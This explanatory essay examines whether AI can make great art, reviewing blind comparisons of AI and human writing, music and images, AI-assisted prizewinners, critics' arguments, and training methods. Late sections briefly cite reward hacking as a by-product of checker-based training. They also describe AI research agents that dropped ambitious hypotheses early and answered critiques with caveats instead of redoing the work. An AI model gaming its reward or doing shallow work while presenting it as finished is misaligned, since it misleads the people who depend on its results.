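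Experts disliked the prompted writing that general readers slightly preferred, but both groups favoured the fine-tuned writing. Fine-tuning also removed many of the habits that make AI writing recognisable. A detection program flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. David Cropley, who argues that language models cannot rise above amateur creativity, told Live Science that highly creative people would recognise the weaknesses of AI systems. His prediction fits the prompted models but not the fine-tuned ones, and all of these models are now old.

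The two groups also judged the writing differently. General readers barely agreed with one another about its quality, scoring about 0.1 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts scored 0.41 for the prompted passages and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones. The general readers' verdict is therefore an average of very different tastes, while the experts seem to share a standard. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared the reasons the judges gave. General readers often said that a passage flowed well or was easier to follow, whereas experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. After learning that they had chosen AI writing, many experts said they no longer trusted their own judgment.

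That paper appears to describe the same experiment, so it isn't a replication. It reports that experts preferred human work to prompted AI work in 82.7% of cases, compared with the 73% implied by the table. The gap is about what we would expect if the 82.7% counts the majority verdict of the three experts who judged each pair.

The fine-tuned models had an advantage because they trained on an author's complete works, while the human writers had only 20 samples and whatever they had already read. Each model wrote only one passage, so the result is based on 30 pieces of AI writing. The human passages were imitations by writers mostly at the start of their careers, and a student's imitation of Han Kang is much easier to beat than her own writing.

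Chakrabarty and colleagues see independent support in a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and 54% preferred the AI's. Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson published the quiz on 9 March 2026 (Tures, *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*). It was far larger than the fine-tuning experiment but much less controlled. An AI chose the human passages and then wrote its own versions. According to the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026), some of the AI's choices were not especially good, and any reader of modern American poetry would probably recognise one of them. Nobody seems to have repeated the fine-tuning experiment with a new panel of experts.

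Short passages may also hide AI's weaknesses. FlowingData (2026) points out that the quiz passages did not require sustained coherence, and expects longer passages to favour humans for now. The best evidence on longer texts comes from translation. In *AI translation of literary texts is “fine”* (2026), keen readers of fiction compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts from books. When they read closely, they preferred the human version in 522 of 772 choices, or 68%. When they read for the experience, 19 of 30 preferred it, which could easily be chance. A translator doesn't have to invent the plot or the characters, so this tests whether AI can sustain good prose but not whether it can write a novel.

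### What a label does

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 passages from an English translation of *Exercises in Style* (1947), in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways. They then asked 556 people which version of each passage better matched the intended style. People chose the AI's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% when the labels were swapped. The texts were the same throughout, so the labels alone made a difference of 13.7 percentage points between the correct and swapped conditions, enough to change which version people chose more often.

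Haverals and Martin also gave the task to 13 AI models, which showed a stronger bias against AI than people did. The models chose the AI's versions 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% when they were swapped, so anyone who uses a language model as a critic should hide the authors' names from it.

Labels don't always matter this much. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people each read one of two 200-word stories by Claude. The stories averaged 4.72 out of 7 under a human name, 4.52 under Claude's and 4.37 with no author named, but these differences could be due to chance. However, readers' typical estimate of the writing time was 148 minutes for the human and 6 minutes for Claude.

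Differences between the experiments could explain this. Haverals and Martin showed people two labelled texts side by side, which invites them to take sides. Todasco and Cesare showed readers only one, and their sample was too small to detect a slight penalty. Porter and Machery's human label included the name of a famous poet, so part of its 0.81-point effect may come from the poet's prestige. Labels can clearly change people's opinions, but no single "AI penalty" applies to every work.

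### Music

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) paired songs that people had made using the AI service Suno with songs by independent artists from a collection that predates such services. It analysed answers from 308 listeners. When listeners picked one song as the AI's, they were right 53% of the time if the songs were paired at random, which is no better than guessing, and 66% of the time if the songs were similar in sound and genre. Listeners who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music. In 43% of cases, listeners said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. Counting those answers as failures, people identified the AI song only about a third of the time.

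A more widely reported figure comes from an October 2025 survey by Ipsos for the streaming service Deezer. Ipsos played two AI tracks and one human track to 9,000 people in eight countries, and 97% failed, according to aivancity's *The AI composes so well that the human ear can’t tell*. But RAIN News' *RAIN Notes* explains that listeners had to sort all three tracks correctly to pass. Tossing a coin for each track would achieve that 12.5% of the time, so the 3% pass rate is worse than guessing, perhaps because many listeners flagged nothing as AI.

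Listeners' preferences in music seem much like readers' preferences in poetry. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) cites an earlier study in which listeners who didn't know the source preferred AI music 66.7% of the time, while those who knew it rated the human music 80% higher. Figueiredo and colleagues cite another comparison in which people generally preferred AI songs to those of independent artists. Neither result shows how AI would do against the best human musicians.

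In October 2026 a music theorist and composer who posts on X as aug5thmusic started a test closer to that question, using sixteen one-minute baroque pieces, some by people and the rest by recent AI systems. Participants guess where each piece came from, say how confident they are, rate it, and say whether they recognise it. The recognition question is useful because someone who knows a piece already knows where it came from. Koenfucius (2026), who loves baroque music but is no expert, describes taking the test in *Art-ificial Intelligence?*, recognising none of the pieces, finding many unimpressive and labelling most as AI with low confidence. No results seem to have appeared by early December.

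AI has already passed for a baroque composer over short stretches, so it wouldn't be new if AI did very well in the new test. *Automatic Stylistic Composition of Bach Chorales with Deep LSTM* describes BachBot, an earlier system. When 2,336 people tried to tell its music from Bach's, they did only about 1% better than guessing. The ratings in the new test may be more informative, since they could show whether people also think the AI's pieces are good.

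### Pictures

Chen and colleagues' main data come from a test that Scott Alexander ran on the blog Astral Codex Ten in 2024. He posted 24 well-regarded pictures by humans, from fifteenth-century panels to digital art, and 26 by AI. More than 11,000 people tried to tell which were which, and the median score was 60% correct. People who described art as their job or greatest passion averaged 67%.

After making their guesses, people named a favourite. AI had made 55.6% of the favourites, slightly more than its 52.2% share of the other pictures the same people judged. People thought a human had made their own favourite 77% of the time, while others thought so of the same pictures only 55% of the time. This was equally true of human and AI favourites. People may take their enjoyment as evidence of a human artist, or they may enjoy a picture more once they believe a human made it. The test can't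 separate these explanations.

The people who most disliked AI art were the most accurate at telling it from human art, but 47% of them still chose an AI picture as their favourite. Of those who did, 80% believed a human had made it.

Alexander took his AI pictures from people who make AI art, and he left out those with obvious faults such as deformed hands. His result shows what AI can do when a human chooses from its output, but leaves open whether AI could make such choices well itself. Porter and Machery used the first five poems ChatGPT wrote for each poet, so no human picked out the best ones.

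### From a good page to a great book

The blog post *a simple question about ai and art* asks why nearly every attempt to prove that AI can write literature uses short excerpts and models trained to imitate particular professionals. The excerpts are short partly because, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues in 2025, a language model could not yet keep a long story coherent and well plotted without human help. They add that human novelists also work passage by passage, so good passages are a meaningful start. But a reader of 450 words can't tell whether the writer could plan a plot or write an ending that changes the meaning of the opening.

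Testing imitation is an even bigger limitation when the question is about genius. If judges choose the passage closest to Han Kang's style, a writer who invents a new style will lose. Fine-tuning a model on one author and running it cost a median of $81, but that low cost depended on the author having already written the books. In Boden's terms, the models explored styles that other people had created.

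Popularity is a poor guide too, and Davis gives an example that involves no machines. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards asked his students to comment on thirteen poems without the authors' names. They praised a bombastic piece by Alfred Noyes, which one student compared to Keats. They responded coldly to a magnificent sonnet by John Donne, and one student called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins the worst he had ever read. A blind vote among those students would have been little help in identifying the great poets. Their responses also cast doubt on the idea that human genius is obvious on the page, since students of literature failed to see it in Donne's sonnet without his name attached.

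Having expert panels judge full-length work could answer many of these objections. The Booker Prizes website describes a hypothetical AI novel that is entered under a pseudonym and wins the prize. A proper experiment would ask for original novels instead of imitations, and for many of them, so that one lucky success didn't decide the result. The agreement among Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts suggests that such a panel's verdict would be informative.

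Such a study wouldn't be impossibly expensive. Suppose experts really prefer one side 63% of the time, as the 30 translation readers did. With 110 judges, each comparing a different pair of novels, researchers would have about an 80% chance of a statistically clear result. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid experts $75 to judge the quality of ten pairs of passages, totaling up to 9,000 words. At that rate, reading 110 pairs of 100,000-word novels would cost about $180,000. Commissioning the human novels at $25,000 each, the fee the paper assumes for its writers, would add $2.75 million. The total, about $2.9 million, is less than a third of the estimated cost of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run.

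If the AI novels won, they would have beaten novels by good new writers, which is far more than any current experiment shows. To compare AI with the greatest writers, the judges would need human books of that standard that they had not already read. The judges could say whether a novel was excellent and unlike anything they knew, but not whether it would change how other novelists write.

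## Has AI made a great work of art, and what might prevent it?

On 11 March 2025, Sam Altman posted a short story by an unreleased OpenAI model and said it was the first time AI writing had really struck him. His eleven-word prompt asked for a metafictional literary story (one that draws attention to being fiction) about AI and grief. The 1,200-word story is narrated by a language model that imitates a woman's dead lover to console her, then reveals that it made up the couple to satisfy a prompt. The Guardian published the story the next day as "A Machine-Shaped Hand".

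Reviews were mixed. The novelist Jeanette Winterson found it "beautiful and moving" for reflecting on its own limits, according to The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing*. The journalist Mathew Ingram, in *Can OpenAI do creative writing?*, also thought it was pretty good. But the literary scholar Rachele Dini (2025), in *Literature Is Not a Vibe*, complained that some sentences come close to poetry and then turn into nonsense, such as one in which the word "selenium" tastes of rubber bands. One of the more evocative phrases, "a democracy of ghosts", comes from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pnin*, as The Drift's *Close reading ChatGPT's "metafiction"* points out.

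Max Read, who writes a newsletter on technology and culture, took a middle view of the story. He would have been impressed if a 19-year-old had written it, though he would have told the writer to read only real books. He quoted the scholar Ezra Feldman, who liked the line "grief, as I've learned, is a delta" but objected to the description of constraints humming like a server farm, because constraints don't hum.

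Newer models can write at much greater length. David Corn (2026), in *I asked AI to write a novel. It's not so bad*, gave Claude a 77-word plot about a struggling writer who secretly uses a chatbot. A few minutes later he had a fifteen-chapter novel, which he judged "not so bad."

### Books and prizes

James Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists prizewinning works that involved AI and records what people contributed to each. These are some of the best documented.

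| Work | Prize | Who did what |
|---|---|---|
| ***Výsledky vzniku*** (poems) | Slovakia's annual prize for the best original poetry book, 2021 | Two people trained GPT-2 on 2,108 Slovak works, then chose and lightly edited its poems |
| ***The Land of Machine Memories*** (story) | Second prize in a Chinese science-fiction contest, 2023 | AI generated the title and prose over 66 rounds of human prompting |
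| ***Sympathy Tower Tokyo*** (novel) | Akutagawa Prize, 2024 | Rie Kudan used ChatGPT for about one page of 143 |
| ***Modest Skill "Tidying Up" Is the Strongest!*** (web novel) | Grand Prize in a Japanese fantasy contest, 2025 | AI produced a large majority of the text, according to the author |
| **"Erinnerung"** (story) | Excellence Award, Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award, 2026 | ChatGPT produced initial material, which Rino Takinouchi corrected and extended, with a new ending |

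Kudan's novel won the Akutagawa, one of Japan's most prestigious literary prizes, but Kudan wrote nearly all of it. The Chinese contest gave awards to 90 of about 200 entries, and 18 stories shared second prize. The Slovak poems are therefore the most impressive case of a mostly machine-written book winning against human ones. GPT-2 is primitive by today's standards, so the book's success probably owes a lot to the people who chose the poems.

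The Hoshi award allows AI, so it offers a rough test of whether AI helps. In 2026 the organisers counted 491 of 2,107 entries, or 23%, as partly AI-made. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. If AI made no difference, and the general division had the same share of AI entries as the whole contest, the chance of at least three such winners would be:

4 × 0.233³ × 0.767 + 0.233⁴ ≈ 0.04

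But one of the three apparently used AI only to name a fictional disease. The chance of at least two such winners is 23%, so the result is weak evidence that AI helped.

Other prizewinners deny having used AI. In May 2026 "The Serpent in the Grove", by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, had just won a regional Commonwealth Short Story Prize when the detection program Pangram rated it as 100% AI-generated. The foundation that runs the prize interviewed all five regional winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, according to The Indian Express' *Commonwealth Foundation backs winners of 2026 short story prize after AI review*. It concluded that none of them had used AI to write their stories, and later named Nazir the overall winner. The Caine Prize for African Writing also reviewed its 2026 winner, Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, and found no evidence of AI. The Caine Prize's *Press*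 page cites four drafts representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing.

The case of Thélyson Orélien is less clear. His novel *C'était ça ou mourir*, about a Haitian refugee, won the Prix du Roman Fnac on 21 September. Four days later the Académie Goncourt removed it from the sixteen novels in contention for France's most famous literary prize, because it thought AI had very likely produced most of the book (Yaktu, 2026, *Le Goncourt retire « C'était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection*). In October Orélien's Quebec publisher said an outside expert had found traces of AI in the metadata of some working files, but the publisher doesn't know how much of the text AI produced (Bouhadjera, 2026, *IA et Thélyson Orélien*). Orélien denies that AI wrote even one sentence of the novel, though he has admitted plagiarism in earlier work. The AI detector Pangram gave the novel a score of 94%, but it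 also gave 73% to a novel from 2006, long before AI writing tools existed (Kahl, 2026, *Thélyson Orélien*).

Anyone who wrote a great novel with AI would have good reason to hide it, so the works that people openly credit to AI may not be the best it has helped produce. But the disputed books can't be used as evidence of better work, because nobody knows how much of them, if any, AI wrote.

### Songs, pictures and films

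AI has had more popular success in music. In November 2026, "Did You Dream of Being an Adult?", a rock ballad by the virtual singer MEOMURU, spent at least three days at the top of Melon, a major Korean chart. AI supplied the melody, arrangement and vocals, while two experienced producers designed the lyrics and the overall direction, according to The Korea Daily's *AI music* (2026). That April, "Celebrate Me" by IngaRose, another virtual singer, reached number one on the global iTunes chart. Origo's *Nem létező énekesnő került a zenei toplista élére* (2026) reports that, according to her Instagram page, people write her lyrics and Suno generates the voice and music.

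"Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, reached number 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, but how much a human contributed to it is disputed. After months of denials, he admitted using AI but said it had nothing to do with the recording process, according to *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer* (Catlin, 2026). The producer Medasin argues that AI generated the whole song and that Fenix Flexin only layered his own voice on top. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot 100 Hit* (2026) finds Medasin's argument convincing and calls the song "genuinely terrible".

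Chart positions can also make an audience look larger than it is. Breaking Rust, an apparently AI-made act, topped a US chart of country downloads in 2025 with only a few thousand sales, according to Prospect's *Angine de Poitrine* (2026). Jenesaispop's *Adáptate o muere* (2026) reports that the music site Pitchfork gave the rapper Tyga's AI-assisted album *$tarface* a score of 0.0. Tyga says that the writing and vocals are his own, so the score may not reflect on the AI alone.

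AI has had more success with art museums. In 2023 the Museum of Modern Art in New York acquired *Unsupervised*, in which a model trained on the museum's collection generates constantly changing shapes on a huge screen. The artist Refik Anadol and his studio designed the system and the display. The critic Jerry Saltz compared the work to a lava lamp. Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, after Allen tried at least 624 prompts and edited the result.

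Jacob Adler's *Total Pixel Space* won the top prize at a 2025 AI film festival run by Runway, which sells AI video tools. The prize is therefore weak evidence of how the film compares with the best films made without AI.

None of these works has a reputation close to that of a great novel, song or painting. The possible reasons lead to very different predictions about what future systems will do.

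### Too few choices

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in a 2024 New Yorker essay, *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, that art results from making many choices. By his rough count, the author of a 10,000-word story makes about 10,000 choices, while someone who types a 100-word prompt makes about 100. The program must fill in the rest. Chiang thinks it can do this by averaging other writers' choices, which leads to bland prose, or by imitating a particular style, which leads to derivative prose. By this measure, Altman made eleven choices for a story, and Corn made 77 for a novel.

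Chiang accepts that somebody who works hard enough can make art with AI. His example is the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images and exhibited 20. Choosing about one image in 5,000 narrows the possibilities only as much as answering 12 or 13 yes-or-no questions. Miller also kept revising his prompts, which gave him more control. Still, the example suggests that the number of choices is a poor measure of artistic control, because some choices matter far more than others.

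Chiang's argument is a good reason not to give Altman credit for the story, but it doesn't show that the story must be bad. A patron who orders a painting in eleven words also makes very few choices, and the painter makes the rest. Whether a model's own choices can be any good depends on Chiang's further claim that it can only average or imitate, which researchers can test.

### A life behind the work

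In January 2023 a fan sent the songwriter Nick Cave lyrics that ChatGPT had written in his style. Cave answered on his website that the song "sucks". He argued that songs arise out of suffering, meaning the inner struggle of creating something, and that "data doesn't suffer". ChatGPT has been nowhere and endured nothing, so in his view it has no limitations to struggle against. Axios' *AI's creative block* (2025) similarly observes that a language model has never felt sunlight on its arm or known a parent, and feels no need to share such experiences.

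Science and Culture Today's *Could Orwell's Novel-Writing Machine Actually Write a Good Novel?* (2026) notes that George Orwell nearly died in the Spanish Civil War, where he saw how Stalinists behaved, and later drew on what he had learned for *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Somebody might now write a similar book with AI, but only because Orwell had those experiences first and wrote them down.

Writers can also use other people's experiences. Stephen Crane was born after the American Civil War and had never seen a battle when he wrote *The Red Badge of Courage*, a classic novel about a frightened soldier in that war. A language model's training text contains far more first-hand accounts of war than Crane could have read. Cave could answer that Crane knew fear and shame from his own life, while a model has only the words for them. Cave's argument is strongest for experiences nobody has described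 yet, since a model can learn about them only after somebody writes about them. This is a serious handicap for a war novel but a much smaller one for a fugue or an abstract painting.

Having something at stake could also matter by making artists throw out work that is merely adequate. If so, a system that rejected such work for any other reason would get the same benefit without feeling anything. In 2025 Cave said that a video for his song "Tupelo" had softened his view of AI as an artistic device. The director Andrew Dominik made the video with AI, but he also had his own life to draw on.

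### Does training favour the typical?

In Complex's *26 Rappers on What They Think of AI in Music*, the rapper and producer Tyler, the Creator says that AI will never catch up with him because it can only refer to what he has already done. Training might make this worse, since training a model to predict text and training it on human ratings can both favour the familiar. Outputs from one model, or from several, would then come to resemble one another, an effect called homogenisation.

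*Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, 2024) describes an early experiment in which about 300 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and some could ask for up to five. Readers rated the stories by people with access to five ideas as 8.1% more novel, on average, than those by people who worked alone. But stories written with AI ideas were also more alike.

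To measure likeness, researchers use an embedding, a list of numbers that a program assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists a and b, the usual score is:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. If the lists are drawn as arrows, the bottom line corrects for the arrows' lengths. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers.

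Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied this measure much more widely in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. Although the settings allowed plenty of randomness, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models wrote that time is a river, and most of the rest wrote that it is a weaver.

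If fifty attempts at a great idea produce only two metaphors, they are more like two attempts than fifty, and switching to another company's model may not help much. But many people would also say that time is a river. The similarity score also mostly reflects what a text is about, so a great sonnet and a dull one on the same theme can score as similar.

Dini ran an informal version of the test by giving Altman's prompt to ChatGPT-4o ten times. The stories she describes are nearly all about an AI that imitates or tries to recreate a dead person. When she demanded something "REALLY DIFFERENT", she got a story about an AI whose user had died. Some overlap was inevitable because the prompt specified AI and grief, but it didn't require the same plot.

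Other researchers have found ways to restore some of the variety. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to human raters' preference for familiar text. When the researchers asked models for several answers at once, along with the probability of each, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because if diversity is 1 minus similarity, doubling it only lowers a similarity of 0.9 to 0.8.

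Changing the training seems to work better. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave more weight to good answers that differed from others to the same prompt. Their best model, with only 8 billion parameters, produced writing as varied as a collection of human work and about as good as GPT-4o's. So at least some of the sameness comes from how developers have chosen to train their models. But variety alone won't produce a masterpiece. Prospect distinguishes making a convincing imitation of Seurat from inventing pointillism, and someone still has to recognise which of many strange pictures is the new pointillism.

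### Would anyone recognise a masterpiece?

AI has no acknowledged masterpiece in any art, which may be partly because recognition can come late, as it did for van Gogh. Models that can write a passable story have existed for only a few years. The volume of AI work also makes a great one easy to miss. Suno alone generates 7 million songs a day, according to a company document described in Music Times' *How AI-Generated Songs Are Changing the Music Landscape and Challenging Musicians* (2026). At three minutes each, one day's songs would take 40 years to hear. But delay alone can't easily explain the lack of a masterpiece, because recognition is sometimes quick. The audience at the first performance of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony in 1824 applauded enthusiastically.

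People may also refuse to recognise a machine's work, or stop admiring a work once they suspect a machine made it. In 2026 Jerry Falade's first crime novel reportedly sold for $2 million after fourteen bidders competed for it. His agents then withdrew it because they could no longer establish how he had written it, though they still said it had "dazzled" leading publishers, according to Substack's *An author's $2 million book deal was pulled over suspected AI use*. Falade denies using AI. Whether or not he used it, the accusation did not change the quality of the manuscript. Some institutions exclude machines by rule. The Grammy awards, for example, require meaningful human authorship.

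Machine authorship can also attract attention that a work wouldn't otherwise get. *MFA vs. LLM*, in the newsletter countercraft, argues that nobody would have cared about the OpenAI story if a literary magazine had published it under a human name. That is probably true, since Jeanette Winterson reviewed the story, and few short stories by unknown writers get that kind of attention. The two biases have opposite effects, and judges who don't know who made a work have neither.

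### Not good enough, or not art at all?

Many critics of AI art object both to its quality and to the lack of intent behind it. The headline of Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Thinks This ChatGPT Short Story Is Beautiful* goes on to call the story trash, and the line below it says that ChatGPT cannot add meaning to words without intent. A better story would answer the first objection but not the second, which applies to anything ChatGPT writes because it concerns where the words came from. The Daily Dot is more consistent, arguing that it is pointless to interpret the work of a machine that experiences nothing, and that AI can only ever imitate real art, "good or bad".

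Boden described the same objection. It doesn't depend on the work's quality, so improving the work can't answer it. For the same reason, it gives no grounds for predicting whether the next model's novel will be better or worse than a human's.

The view can still be reasonable, because some readers want to know that another person is speaking to them and would feel cheated if they learned that a moving memoir had no human author. The Indian Express' *When AI vies for literary glory* suggests that literature includes the writer's daily drudgery as well as the finished text. On that basis, a prize can exclude machines however well they write. According to Prospect's *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, France has a new prize for fiction written by AI, the Prix Pascal de Littérature IA, whose entrants must submit their prompts to prove that a machine did the writing.

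Chiang and Cave each make both claims. Chiang predicts that a model's choices will be bland or derivative, and says that a model has no intention to communicate. Cave thought the lyrics were bad, and called them a grotesque mockery of what it is to be human. If a future model wrote a song as good as his best, Cave would be wrong about what a machine without suffering can write, but he could still deny that it was a song in his sense.

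## Does success on checkable problems carry over to matters of taste?

AI now settles famous problems in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it has not produced an acknowledged masterpiece in the arts, where work can't be checked this way. People who expect superintelligence soon have to believe that success will spread from checkable problems to matters of taste, and those who think machines will never show genius have to deny it. Most of the other disagreements between the two sides depend on this one.

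Commentators differ on how far the ability behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis might extend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, expects the methods behind it to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which he says includes making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is too weak for a bomb but comes from a process that might soon produce something stronger. Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding, in which case AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

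Both could be right, since Yudkowsky's claim covers only what we can test, and nobody has a reliable test for a good wedding. The second possibility seems odd mainly because human abilities tend to go together. Anyone who can do advanced mathematics can almost certainly count the letters in a word, but an AI system may manage only one of the two. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls this "jagged intelligence", according to Prospect. A person who proved the Riemann hypothesis would probably also be a good judge of other mathematics, but we can't assume the same of a machine.

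### How a judge's errors get into the work

When a model is trained on checkable tasks, a program typically gives each answer 1 point if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Open-ended requests have no correct answer, so developers usually ask people to choose between pairs of answers, then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model scores the first model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more common, including any that the reward model overrates.

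Suppose a model writes three kinds of poem. Dull poems make up 90% of its output and deserve 2 out of 10. Polished poems make up 9% and deserve 6. The last 1% are strange and great, and deserve 9. The judge correctly gives the dull poems 2, but gives the polished ones 8 and the great ones only 7, because the great ones are hard to follow. Suppose also that in each round of training, every point from the judge doubles a poem's weight in the output, and the shares are then rescaled to total 100%.

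| | Before training | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge's average score** | 2.6 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| **Average score deserved** | 2.4 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| **Share of great poems** | 1% | 4.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |

The training makes the typical poem much better. But the great poems soon start to disappear, and the judge's scores don't reflect this. If the judge scored every poem correctly, great poems would make up 87% of the output after two rounds.

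A less discerning judge would also work. If it still gave polished poems 8 and great ones 9, great poems would make up 64% of the output after four rounds. The judge only has to rank the best work first, but people often fail to do this, as I. A. Richards's students did with Donne's sonnet. Prospect doubts that most of the hourly paid workers who rate AI answers can tell a great essay from an adequate one, and suggests hiring literary critics.

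Developers can also use a language model as the judge. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes training one model to compare pairs of texts according to principles of good writing, while another learns from those comparisons. The training was stable, so creative writing can benefit from reinforcement learning without a checker, although how good the writing can get still depends on the judge.

Checkers cause problems because they ignore everything except correctness. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) lists less varied answers, unnatural prose and reward hacking among the results. The paper adds a network that learns to tell the model's answers from human ones, and rewards the model for fooling it as well as for being correct. This improved the style without losing accuracy. But it rewards resemblance to existing human work, so it is a poor way to encourage inventions like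 cubism.

### From mathematics to conversation

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether training on mathematics improves open-ended answers. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in the same way on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on competition mathematics, using a checker to mark its answers. They trained another on ordinary chat requests, using a reward model to score its responses and providing no correct answers.

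| | Before training | Mathematics with a checker | Chat with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics problems solved** | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| **Programming problems solved** | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| **Open-ended answers preferred to a reference model's** | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

Practice in mathematics carried over only partly to conversation. Another model, trained with a checker on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, reached just 30.3% on the open-ended test. Practice in chat carried over almost completely to mathematics, though training with the checker still gave slightly better results on the hardest competition problems.

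Sceptics can point to the plateau, though optimists can reply that the model got past it as soon as it had a suitable judge and suitable prompts. Neither should rely too heavily on the result, because an AI judged the conversations and its preferences may resemble the reward model's. (A second AI judge gave lower scores but put the models in the same order.) The untrained model was also so bad at conversation that much of its early gain may have come from learning to give a complete, orderly answer. We can infer little from the experiment about whether a leading model that already writes well would write better fiction after more practice at proofs.

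### Predicting world events

Forecasting politics and business seems to require judgement more than proof. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that in early September 2026 two AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. Metaculus (2026), which runs the tournament, had projected in February that AI would pass professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had already matched superforecasters on a changing set of questions.

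The win fits Yudkowsky's reading, because forecasts can be checked once the event has happened. Developers don't have to wait for new events. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, they can give a system only the information available before a past event, compare its forecast with what happened, change its instructions and run it again. Human forecasters can't retry a forecast this way because they would remember the outcome.

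Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, offers a more surprising explanation. It argues that AI's judgement is generally worse than ours, but that judgement matters less in forecasting than it seemed to. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. An AI can do a week's research in half an hour, and Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. Some of what we call taste in other fields may also be a shortcut that an AI wouldn't need if it could do the research fast enough.

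About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. An example is how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts there expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind the top superforecasters. Conditional questions are harder to learn from because if the Democrats lose, nobody finds out what would have followed a victory. Choosing a research project involves much the same kind of question, because it depends on what we would find if we spent a year on it.

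### Research ideas before and after the work

In a 2024 study, Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang of Stanford had experts rate research ideas about language models without knowing whether an AI or a human researcher had written them. The experts rated the AI's ideas as more novel. For a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI's ideas and 19 of the human ones. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it, which other experts reviewed blind.

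Before anyone tried them, the AI's ideas had an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10, and the human ideas 4.6. After people tried them, the AI's average fell to 3.4 and the human average to 4.0. With so few projects, the final difference could be due to chance, but the larger fall in the AI's scores is statistically significant.

The ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now very old, so the scores are little evidence about current models. The findings about the experts are less likely to become outdated. Their ratings of an idea mostly predicted poorly how the project would turn out. Among the AI's ideas, those that sounded more exciting on paper even tended to be less exciting in practice. Training a model on such ratings would teach it to write proposals that sound exciting, much as the judge in the example teaches a model to write polished poems.

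In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 do the whole project. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. But when the original authors reviewed the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference, they rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

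The agents started with hypotheses much like the authors' own but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half their budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of starting again.

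If AI is better at spotting weak research than at avoiding it, developers could use AI reviewers' ratings as a reward in training. But the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, and both final papers were bad, so nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good one. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew AI had written them. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in nearly all the same ways, though both companies have since released stronger models.

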